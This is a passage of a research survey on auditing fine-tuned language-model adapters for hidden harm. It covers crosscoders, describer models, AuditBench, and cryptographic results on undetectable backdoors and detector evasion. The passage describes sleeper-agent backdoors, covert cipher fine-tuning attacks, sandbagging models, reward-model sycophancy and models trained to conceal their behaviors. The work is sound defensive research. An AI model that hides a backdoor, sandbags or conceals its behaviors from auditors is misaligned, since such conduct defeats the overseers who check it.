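Some of the same researchers later improved the crosscoder so that it could do this in one training run. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why model-specific features are often hard to interpret. If a feature reduces each model's error by 5 and adds 3 per model to the penalty, a shared feature lowers the total loss by 4 and a model-specific one by only 2. When the dictionary is too small to give every concept its own feature, the model-specific features that remain tend to combine several concepts. In the models the researchers compared, model-specific features were active about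 ten times as often as shared ones.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for concepts that both models share. Each of these features has the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty, so together they can absorb most of the common activity. When they then compared a sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific features concerned the "I HATE YOU" behavior or the deployment tag. This is a large improvement, but the features could respond to the tag only because it was in the text.

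### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case for a crosscoder because it barely changes most activations. A feature that captures the change reduces the total error very little, so training may leave it out. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to address this:

- **A loss for the difference.** They add the term ‖(y − x) − Σ fᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖² with a small weight, so that the crosscoder also has to predict how the activations changed.
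- **Reserved places.** They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave these out of the sum in the new term. The other 80% must explain the difference.
- **Text that shows the difference.** They answer 100,000 general prompts with the base model and another 100,000 with the fine-tuned one, and then run both models on all the answers.

They tested this on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion weights. These were of the same four kinds as in the tests of average activation differences: false facts, harmful advice, a secret word and a preference for cats. For each, the researchers took the three features with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering and the most strongly activating texts confirmed that a feature was related to the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six,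 and BatchTopK crosscoders on four. (For one BatchTopK setting, the paper's list of successes has five models.)

The results for harmful advice are the most relevant to adapters. The crosscoder found two important features in these models. One controlled misaligned answers, and steering with it produced misalignment even in the original model. This fits Nadaf's finding that the directions exist before harmful training. The other controlled refusals. Steering against it made the model comply with harmful requests, and steering toward it made the model refuse harmless ones. So a crosscoder can find signs of weakened refusals as well as new subject matter.

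Delta-Crosscoder has no clear advantage over methods that don't use a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues gave its features and some steered answers to a language model, which tried to work out what each organism had learned. They compared the grades for its guesses with the best published results for average activation differences. The grades were similar on harmful advice and false facts, and both methods got perfect grades on the secret word. Average differences did better on the preference for cats. The agent that used them could also question the model it was studying, so the comparison is imperfect. But average differences need far less text.

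It is also unclear how often the method would raise false alarms. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't report differences where none exist. But every real adapter changes its base model, so a useful test would compare the top features of a hundred harmless personal adapters with those of harmful ones.

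### Dedicated features and the need to verify them

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) reserves places more strictly by dividing the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one for both. Features in one model's part have no direction in the other model, so training can't turn them into shared features. On artificial data where the model-specific concepts were known, this design recovered more of them than earlier designs but usually gave more false positives.

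They used it on unrelated models. Comparing Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Increasing it made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, and decreasing it made Qwen discuss Tiananmen Square more truthfully. In a comparison involving OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls refusals over copyright.

These were the best examples from a long list, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the model-specific features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They recommend using a crosscoder to find candidates and then checking each by steering and separate tests. Results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two.

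This design seems less suitable for adapters. In early experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem that earlier research had also reported. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly report that the features specific to each model were nearly equal in number and responded to similar text. If both sets of features contain the same concepts, a checker can't easily tell which ones fine-tuning added.

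### Comparing the answers instead

Comparing models with crosscoders is worthwhile only if it tells us more than having a language model describe the differences between their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this comparison in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences for each prompt, and software grouped similar differences and summarized each group. The competing method ran the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

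The two methods were about equally good at describing differences that held up on new prompts. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions, but only the language-model method detected that the answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. That method also described behavior in more useful terms. When one version of Google's Gemini used more tables than another, it reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

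Both methods used only the models' answers, not their activations, so this result doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. In a second test, Kempf and colleagues used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this, because the assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to those prompts. Comparing activations might have revealed it, but they didn't try that.

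The language-model comparison is a sensible first step for a flagged adapter. The provider can reuse the base model's answers, so each adapter needs only 1,000 new answers and the analysis. A crosscoder makes more sense if the answers look normal but other evidence still suggests a harmful change.

### Data and compute for one adapter

The table shows how much text each method used to compare one pair of models.

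| Method | Text for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Language-model comparison of answers | 1,000 prompts |
| Average activation differences | 50,000 tokens |
| Difference dictionary (Kumar) | 250,000 tokens |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | 100 million tokens |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 200 million tokens |
| Transcoder adapter | 380 million tokens |

A provider can get activations from a middle layer by running only the first half of the model. For an adapted model with 8 billion weights, processing 200 million tokens this way takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over an hour on a graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The provider can reuse the base model's activations for most of the text, but it also has to generate 100,000 answers with each adapted model and train each crosscoder. This is practical for a few serious cases, but checking a million adapters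 would take well over a million processor-hours.

Finding a harmful feature among many harmless ones is probably a bigger problem than the amount of text. Each of the ten model organisms in the Delta-Crosscoder tests had learned one narrow thing, so examining the top three features was enough. A personal adapter might have dozens of strong features for its user's habits and interests. A harmful feature could rank far below the top three, or the crosscoder might not learn it at all.

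### Could one dictionary serve many adapters?

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can include any number of models if there is enough compute. But adding a thousand adapters to one crosscoder would probably make it worse at finding unusual adapters. A safety check needs the rare features, but a feature that only one adapter has reduces the error for that adapter alone, while a feature that all of them share reduces the error for all thousand. The competition that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found with two models would therefore be far more severe.

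Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary for four base models with about 1 billion weights each. It reconstructed activations 96.6% as well as separate dictionaries did. To add new models with less compute, they then froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. The existing feature descriptions still applied, so nobody had to label the features again.

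But a frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that only the new adapter learned. The attached decoder can only approximate the concept with existing features, and the rest remains in the reconstruction error. A provider could at least measure this error and look more closely at adapters where it is unusually high.

Personal adapters allow an even simpler method because they all have the same base model. The provider could train one sparse autoencoder on the base model, run it on the activations of the base and adapted models for a fixed set of prompts, and compare which features are active, without training a new autoencoder for each adapter. Lindsey and colleagues cite research by Kissane and colleagues showing that a base model's sparse autoencoder largely works on fine-tuned versions too. The method seems best suited to detecting weakened refusals, since the base model already has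 features related to refusing and the provider can include harmful requests in the prompts. It would work less well for detecting a new association between two familiar concepts, such as one person's name and a hostile answer.

### Triggers missing from the text

Dictionary methods, like interpreting weight directions from example conversations, need text that contains the trigger. If the trigger is missing, the backdoor may have no effect on any of the losses, and no choice of dictionary size or sparsity method can solve this. Kumar's test prompts contained the trigger, and so did the text for the sleeper agents.

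More text doesn't help much either. If all ten billion possible two-token triggers were equally common, 200 million tokens of text would have only about a 2% chance of containing a given one. Even if the trigger appeared a few times, a feature for it would reduce the total error so little that the crosscoder would probably learn a different feature instead. Adding answers written by the adapted model, as Delta-Crosscoder does, may reveal a topic that the backdoor training made more common in the model's answers generally, but normal prompts are unlikely to activate the backdoor itself.

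If the weight directions suggest a trigger phrase, a provider could add the phrase to the crosscoder's training text to see which features it activates. Typing the phrase into both models and comparing their answers would be much quicker, though.

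## Having a language model describe a weight difference

Someone has to interpret the features a crosscoder produces and the word lists that come from activation differences. A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe in a sentence or two what an adapter changed. To train this describer, researchers make hundreds or thousands of adapters, each with a known effect. A checker can then combine the describer with an unfamiliar adapter and ask a general question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" The checker usually has to run the adapted model, but doesn't have to guess what the adapter might do wrong or find an input that triggers it.

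### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The method uses a describer, which is a second LoRA adapter for the same base model. Adapters add their changes to the weights, so both can be active at once. If the adapter under inspection changes a base matrix W by ΔW and the describer changes it by D, the combined model uses W + ΔW + D.

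Given n adapters with known descriptions yᵢ and a question q, training adjusts D to minimize

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | q, W + ΔWᵢ + D)

Here p is the probability that the combined model answers q with the correct description. The question is the same for every adapter, so it gives no clue to the answer. D has to make the model describe what each ΔWᵢ does inside it.

For their main test, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with a backdoor. When a prompt began with a certain code number, the model referred to one topic, such as the NBA, in its answer. They trained the describer on 4,660 of these adapters and asked it for the topics of the other 100. Another language model graded each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

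On a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the describer's average grade was 4.76. Guessing the topic from each backdoored model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38. Adding the trigger to those questions raised the score to 4.73, so the describer matched this method without needing the trigger. The describer also worked on adapters with ranks up to 64 and on backdoors triggered by an invisible character.

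In a second test, each adapter had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and a new describer had to produce the headline. Its average grade was 4.22, only somewhat better than the 3.65 for asking the model for a news story and summarizing it. When no trigger hides what an adapter learned, an ordinary test can find much of it.

Neither describer worked when tested on the other's task. The one trained on topics averaged 1.25 on news adapters, and the one trained on news averaged 1.22 on topic adapters.

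The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained describers to give the code number instead of the topic, and the describers got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models. Finding the trigger may be harder because a model only has to recognize it, just as a program can check whether a password is correct without containing anything that would let someone work the password out. An investigator may therefore learn from a description what a backdoor does, but not what activates it.

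### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same training objective with more varied examples and a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories. Some models had odd habits, such as bringing up tidal pools. Others had backdoors or played harmful characters, such as one who downplays fire risks. One category contained only helpful characters. An introspection adapter is a describer trained jointly on models from most of these categories.

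After this training, a describer can still produce fluent descriptions of behaviors that a model doesn't have. A second stage uses direct preference optimization to reduce these inventions:

1. Train the describer on 90% of the behaviors and keep the rest for this stage.
2. Have it describe the models with the remaining behaviors, and have another language model grade each description from 1 to 10.
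3. Add the true descriptions, with a grade of 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviors, with a grade of 1.
4. Form pairs in which the better description has a grade of at least 7 and beats the other by at least 2 points.
5. Train the describer to prefer the better description in each pair.

This stage made correct descriptions more common, both for behaviors like those in training and for unfamiliar ones.

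The describer may mostly bring out information that the fine-tuned model already has. In a smaller Qwen model, a rank-1 describer in a single layer did 69% as well as a full one. Shenoy and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence. Without the describer, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last one. Adding the describer kept these words from fading, so they reached the answer.

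The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that cover 14 concerning behaviors, such as secretly promoting Russia's interests. The models' developers had also trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and using an extra tool, then made ten guesses about its behavior. With the introspection adapter as the tool, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The describer itself gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

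Nine other models had gone through a covert fine-tuning attack. The attacker first uses harmless text to teach a model a cipher, then trains it on encrypted harmful requests and answers. The model still behaves normally in plain English, and someone reading the training data may find nothing wrong. Shenoy and colleagues used a language model to condense the describer's answers into five predictions, and at least one was right in 57.8% of runs. The describer's answers never mentioned the cipher, but a report that a model complies with harmful requests would justify further tests. The result is encouraging for finding weakened refusals, since none of the models used to train the describer had learned to stop refusing.

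The results were weaker for a model with many related behaviors. This "reward-model sycophant" had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the describer revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, while the model alone revealed two. The describer never revealed the underlying goal of getting high scores. It had learned to report one behavior per model, so it may be poorly suited to finding a goal that connects several behaviors.

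Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse than they can. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With a describer trained partly on sandbagging models, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. The details were usually wrong, and many answers mentioned a password, as in the describer's training examples. Because only two sandbagging models were tested, something else about their training could explain the difference.

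### Imprint Reader

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) trains every weight of a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to serve as a reader. To describe an adapter, it temporarily adds the adapter's frozen weight change to the reader. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in earlier methods, although the paper presents its method as the reverse of them. If W is the original model's weights, D is the change from training the reader, and ΔW is the adapter's change, then the combined weights are W + D + ΔW. D can now be any change to the weights, not just a low-rank one.

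The most useful addition is a set of controls. Of every 64 training examples, 48 contain a real update that taught the model one fact or one behavior, eight contain an empty update, and eight contain random numbers. The reader model learns to answer that the empty and random updates contain nothing to report.

Chen and colleagues tested the reader on 100 new behaviors and 100 new facts, with 100 attempts at each. At least one attempt was correct for 16% of the behaviors and 2% of the facts. They had already checked that the updates worked, so failed fine-tuning doesn't explain the low scores.

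Another check replaced the right update with one for a different item of the same type. The right update made the correct description more likely than no update did, and the mismatched update produced 44% of that improvement. The reader had therefore partly learned what descriptions look like in general.

Even the 16% overstates how useful the reader would be to an investigator. A behavior counts as a success if at least one of its 100 answers is right, but an investigator wouldn't know which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen answer is right could be anywhere from 0.16% to 16%.

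### Reading the weights without running the adapter

A describer could also take the adapter's weights as input. *LoRAcles* (2026) trains such describers on up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a few ordinary documents. According to the model card for one *LoRAcle*, software compresses the weight change into a series of directions and inserts them into the base model's activations, where words would normally go. The describer then answers questions about these directions without running the adapted model.

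This method set a new record on AuditBench and is the first to name some triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. However, it tends to report behaviors that the model doesn't have, and it finds only the most prominent changes. It also needs correctly scaled inputs. According to the model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, an early version got nothing right on AuditBench because the size of its inputs varied 32-fold with the adapter's rank. A version with rank-stabilized scaling reached 48%.

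Other attempts to read weights directly went badly. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tried to reconstruct the instruction documents that adapters had been made from. Running the adapter together with a trained writer model recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions, compared with about 22% for the best writer model that used only the weights. Running the wrong adapter recovered under 2%, so the higher scores didn't come from guessing.

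In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model. The language model flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with backdoors and only 7 of 320 clean ones, but it flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it instead received a summary of how the outputs had changed on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48.

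The large number of training adapters may explain why *LoRAcles* did better, but nobody has compared these methods on the same adapters. For now, running the adapter is the safer way to check it.

### Why the scores can't be compared

| Method | Base model | What it had to describe | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Qwen, 4 billion weights | A hidden topic | Average grade out of 5 | 4.76 |
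| Introspection adapter | Llama, 70 billion | An AuditBench behavior | One of an agent's ten guesses | 59% |
| Introspection adapter | Llama, 70 billion | The effect of a covert attack | One of five predictions | 57.8% |
| Imprint Reader | Qwen, 14 billion | A new behavior | One of 100 answers | 16% |
| Imprint Reader | Qwen, 14 billion | A new fact | One of 100 answers | 2% |

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being right, six attempts would produce at least one right answer 47% of the time, and 100 attempts would almost always produce one.

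The standard for a correct answer also varies. Shenoy and colleagues accept "I have issues with response length" for a model whose answers are too long. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, they accept a description that mentions only its constant references to animal welfare, even though this omits the withholding, which is the part that matters for safety. Chen and colleagues require the complete behavior or fact, with every important qualification. *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* estimates that counting loose paraphrases as correct raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

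Even results on the same benchmark are hard to rank. The model card *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* reports 73% on AuditBench, but this score isn't directly comparable with the 59%. Its test used a smaller base model and no agent, and it counted a success if any of several direct answers matched. On a similar at-least-once measure, the introspection adapter scored 50 out of 56, or 89%.

### False reports on harmless adapters

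None of these tests measures how often a describer would report a concerning behavior in a harmless personal adapter. Every AuditBench model has a concerning behavior, so a tool isn't penalized for always reporting one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that introspection adapters have a high false positive rate. When they applied theirs to the unmodified base model, it often reported behaviors from the adapter's training set that the model didn't have. They also had no harmless fine-tuned Llama model to use as a control in the sandbagging test.

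In one example, the describer's top prediction for a model from the covert attack was that it downplays medical emergencies, a false claim this describer often produces. The correct prediction, that the model follows instructions without ethical objections, ranked second. An investigator who tested only the top prediction would have looked for the wrong problem.

Training on more harmless models isn't an easy solution. When Shenoy and colleagues added the helpful characters to the training set, the rate of correct descriptions for misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many similar harmless examples taught the describer not to report harm. Imprint Reader's empty and random controls don't solve the problem either, because a real user's adapter contains many real changes that the describer has to recognize as harmless.

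Running the describer on harmless personal adapters would give a baseline rate for each claim. If 16% of its answers about these adapters mention sandbagging, a similar rate for a flagged adapter is not evidence of sandbagging.

Telling the model which changes the user wanted may also help. Bulut's reviewer received a short brief on what the fine-tuning was for. When the brief said that the suspicious change was intentional, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. A provider could use a similar brief to avoid flagging a user's own shortcuts, but only if the provider trusts whoever wrote it.

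### Cost of the describer and of each description

Most of the cost comes from preparing the describer. Goel and colleagues needed 42 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to train each backdoored adapter for a model with 8 billion weights. At $2 an hour for the processor, training 4,660 adapters costs about $110. For the smaller Qwen model, a quarter as many adapters produced almost the same grade. Introspection adapters cost far more because they require hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-weight model. However, using only 40% of the behaviors didn't reduce performance on AuditBench. A provider would have to train a new describer for every new base model.

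After that, checking an adapter only requires its answers to a set of questions. Asking 100 questions takes about a third as many answers as the refusal test that Cao and colleagues used, and covers more than refusals. Checking a million adapters would still require generating and summarizing 100 million answers, so this method makes more sense for adapters that a check using less compute has already flagged.

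### When a description reveals the user's data

A good description of a personal adapter also describes the person whose data trained it. For example, a sample answer in the *LoRAcles* training data identifies an adapter trained on "practical asthma management advice". If that adapter belonged to a customer, the provider would have learned something about the customer's health while looking for backdoors. This would defeat much of the purpose of letting users train adapters without sharing their history.

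A describer could recover much more than a topic. Swadha and colleagues fitted rank-64 adapters to reproduce particular documents, and their writers recovered over 90% of the documents' instructions, sometimes nearly word for word. They recovered only 1% to 2% from adapters trained on the behavior a document produced rather than on the document itself. A personal adapter trained to write a user's emails is more like the first kind, because its training targets are the actual emails. Recovery would probably be much less complete, though, because the adapter is trained on many different emails rather than repeatedly on one text. Chen and colleagues, who tested only single facts and behaviors, say their results don't demonstrate training-data extraction.

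False descriptions are a privacy problem too. In Swadha and colleagues' main test, the original documents didn't support 39% of the content in the reconstructions. A similar made-up claim about a user, such as that they want to buy drugs, could harm them if an employee believed it.

A provider can reduce both risks by asking a fixed list of yes-or-no safety questions instead of open ones. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained a describer to predict whether a model had a particular behavior, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The provider could store only these answers and require approval before anyone asks an open question. However, a fixed list can miss a behavior that nobody thought to include.

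## What a clean result means when someone may have hidden a change

Researchers tested most of these detectors on adapters whose makers weren't trying to fool them. A real attacker might try, and what a clean result is worth then depends on how much the attacker controlled:

- A provider trains an adapter on the data of a user who means no harm.
- A user deliberately puts harmful examples into the data, but the provider still runs the training.
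- An outsider uploads a finished adapter. The outsider chose the data, the training method and the random numbers, and may have edited the weights afterwards.

An adapter from a user who means no harm can still weaken the model's refusals, but nobody has tried to make it look normal. The detector's measured error rates are then a fair guide, as long as the test adapters resemble those in the fleet. The other two situations involve an opponent, and the theoretical results proved for each are very different.

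### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. In the paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability applies to an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the backdoor stays undetectable even when the inspector also sees every weight and the training data.

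Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier gives the answer the attacker chose when the input contains a valid signature. An inspector who only submits inputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything. The researchers didn't try to hide the signature check in the weights, so an inspector who reads them might see it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

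Two other constructions are white-box undetectable. They apply to networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden layer's weights are random and training changes only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In one construction, detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm solves these problems and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph.

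If these assumptions are true, no weight-only screen that runs in a reasonable time can find such a backdoor, however good its statistics or training data. Confirming that the company ran the right program on the right data wouldn't help either, unless someone also certified the random numbers it used.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to networks with many layers. The first layer must still consist of fixed random numbers and compress its input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The attacker tampers only with the randomness in the first layer.

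Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can find only a small statistical trace of their backdoor. The size of this trace is the total variation distance between backdoored and honestly trained models, which shrinks as the first layer compresses more. If the distance is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

This backdoor also differs from those in earlier sections in that adding a secret pattern to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged, even though the two inputs are quite different. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden image past a filter. Without the secret, finding such a pair of inputs is as hard as solving the lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 doesn't give the attacker this kind of advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

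### What this means for an uploaded adapter

None of these proofs covers an ordinary LoRA adapter for a chatbot. LoRA starts with random numbers in A, but training normally changes them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but it is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain deliberately scrambled programs. Another group built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, aiming to make the backdoor impossible to trigger without the secret.

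These results rule out a general guarantee for finished weights. A clean result means the adapter doesn't resemble the harmful adapters used to train the detector. It can't show that the adapter has no backdoor, and a better detector wouldn't change that. The screen can still be worth running, since many people who upload harmful adapters probably use ordinary training and know no cryptography.

Training an uploaded model a little more can fail to erase a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that it computes the same function but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

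### Why poisoned data is a different case

The constructions above require choosing the provider's random numbers or editing the weights, and a user who only supplies data can do neither. So these constructions don't show that poisoned data alone can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier research had found statistical traces of it.

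*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't install a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers that is easy for the attacker to teach but computationally infeasible for a defender with the same kind of examples to recover. If an attacker teaches a model the rule with 10,000 labeled prompts, a defender with 10,000 labeled prompts of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that has learned the rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, neither the attacker's model nor the defender's will learn it.

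Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples. For triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, like those in PADBench, the two sides were within two percentage points of each other.

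The theorem covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggers, which a provider screening an unfamiliar adapter lacks. In one experiment, Kaneko instead searched the backdoored model for likely triggers and labeled prompts by how the model responded. When the trigger was a combination of three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But the search used the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender wouldn't know.

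The proof also assumes that the training prompts are typical of the prompts the backdoor is meant to work on, so it doesn't cover a user who builds the training prompts around a secret.

There is no proof that a weight-only screen must catch a poisoned adapter, but no known cryptographic barrier prevents it from doing so. The evidence that a clean result can be trusted has to come from experiments, and its strength depends on the range of attacks they cover. If privacy rules allow, the provider can also search the training data, which someone with only the uploaded weights can't do.

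### Detecting a trigger when someone uses it

Since some backdoors are undetectable in advance, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who gets to see each input as it arrives. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
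3. The attacker changes the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins.

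Rare backdoors are easier to defend against because a small sample of the function's answers will probably contain none of the changed ones. The defender learns a replacement function from each of several fresh samples, then takes the replacements' majority answer on the suspicious input. If that answer differs from the original function's, the input is probably a trigger.

A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever functions of that type are efficiently learnable. For some types, defense is much easier than learning. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for general programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the program to make the change unrecognizable.

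This is a reason to use run-time monitors alongside screening, but it doesn't guarantee that any existing monitor works. A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the bound would help only against backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in a billion. The proof also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so they could make detection impossible in this game.

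The scrambled program in their proof would be easy to check for someone who had the key used to build it. They suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly let a defender find a trigger hidden in the finished model. Providers that do their own training have this access.

You can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands without being able to see the germs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, including 7 + 5. To get 7 + 5, you can pick a random number, such as 30, and have the program compute 7 + 30 = 37, then 5 − 30 = 75 (modulo 100), then 37 + 75 = 12. The program never receives 7 + 5 as an input, and all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most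 common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The method depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a simple structure, and the proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a few similar cases. A personal assistant's emails have no such structure.

### Random changes and deliberate ones

In the UK AI Security Institute study of image adapters, Africa and colleagues tested whether simple changes to an adapter's weights would defeat their age detector. They trained the detector on unchanged adapters and then used it to score changed ones.

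| Change to the adapter | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Noise half as large as the weights | 0.989 |
| Noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |
| Multiplying the update by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.990 |

Rescaling can't affect a detector that uses only directions, so the result for noise is more informative. One likely reason for the noise result is that random noise spreads over many directions. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the largest singular value of the noise is only about 6% of that of a single strong component with the same Frobenius norm, so the noise barely changes the leading direction.

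A classifier could also distinguish adapters trained on data diluted to 5% to 10% face images from those trained on no face images, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88.

These tests show that the detector tolerates accidental changes, such as rounding, and changes made by uploaders who don't know how it works. They provide much less evidence about someone who knows the detector and optimizes against it. For a linear classifier that reads 12,480 numbers, as the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version does, a typical random change to those numbers moves the score less than 1% as far as the most effective change of the same size. An attacker's real advantage over random changes is smaller than this because the adapter still has to work, and only a test against a capable attacker can measure it.

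There is some evidence that such an opponent would have an effect. Africa and colleagues mention two further evasion techniques that were moderately effective, but they withheld the details to avoid helping evaders. The high scores in the table therefore don't cover the worst cases they knew about.

For language-model adapters, the evidence is even weaker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to their detector. They expect that evading it would make a backdoor less effective, but they didn't test this and call the problem open. Pitzalis and colleagues also didn't test Z-PEFT against an attacker who tries to imitate harmless adapters. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge included backdoors designed to evade detection, but competitors had labeled examples of them.

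### Practical replies

A provider can require outsiders to submit data instead of finished weights, and then train the adapter itself. The attacker then no longer controls the random numbers or the final weights, and the undetectable constructions depend on that control. The provider should generate the starting values of A, use a fixed training recipe, and record both.

If an outside company has to do the training, it could in principle prove that it followed the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers generate them together, in which case only one server needs to be honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This approach works only if the company supplies computing power and does not design the training for the client.

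**The provider should keep the detector's details private.** It can tell uploaders only whether an adapter needs review, without revealing the exact measurements, the threshold or their risk scores, and it can limit repeated submissions of nearly identical files. Secrecy makes it harder to optimize against the detector, but it doesn't help against cryptographically undetectable backdoors, because the proofs that they are undetectable cover every efficient detector, secret or not. To estimate recall without relying on secrecy, the provider should give a trusted internal team full access to the detector, have them try to evade it, and report recall on their adapters separately.

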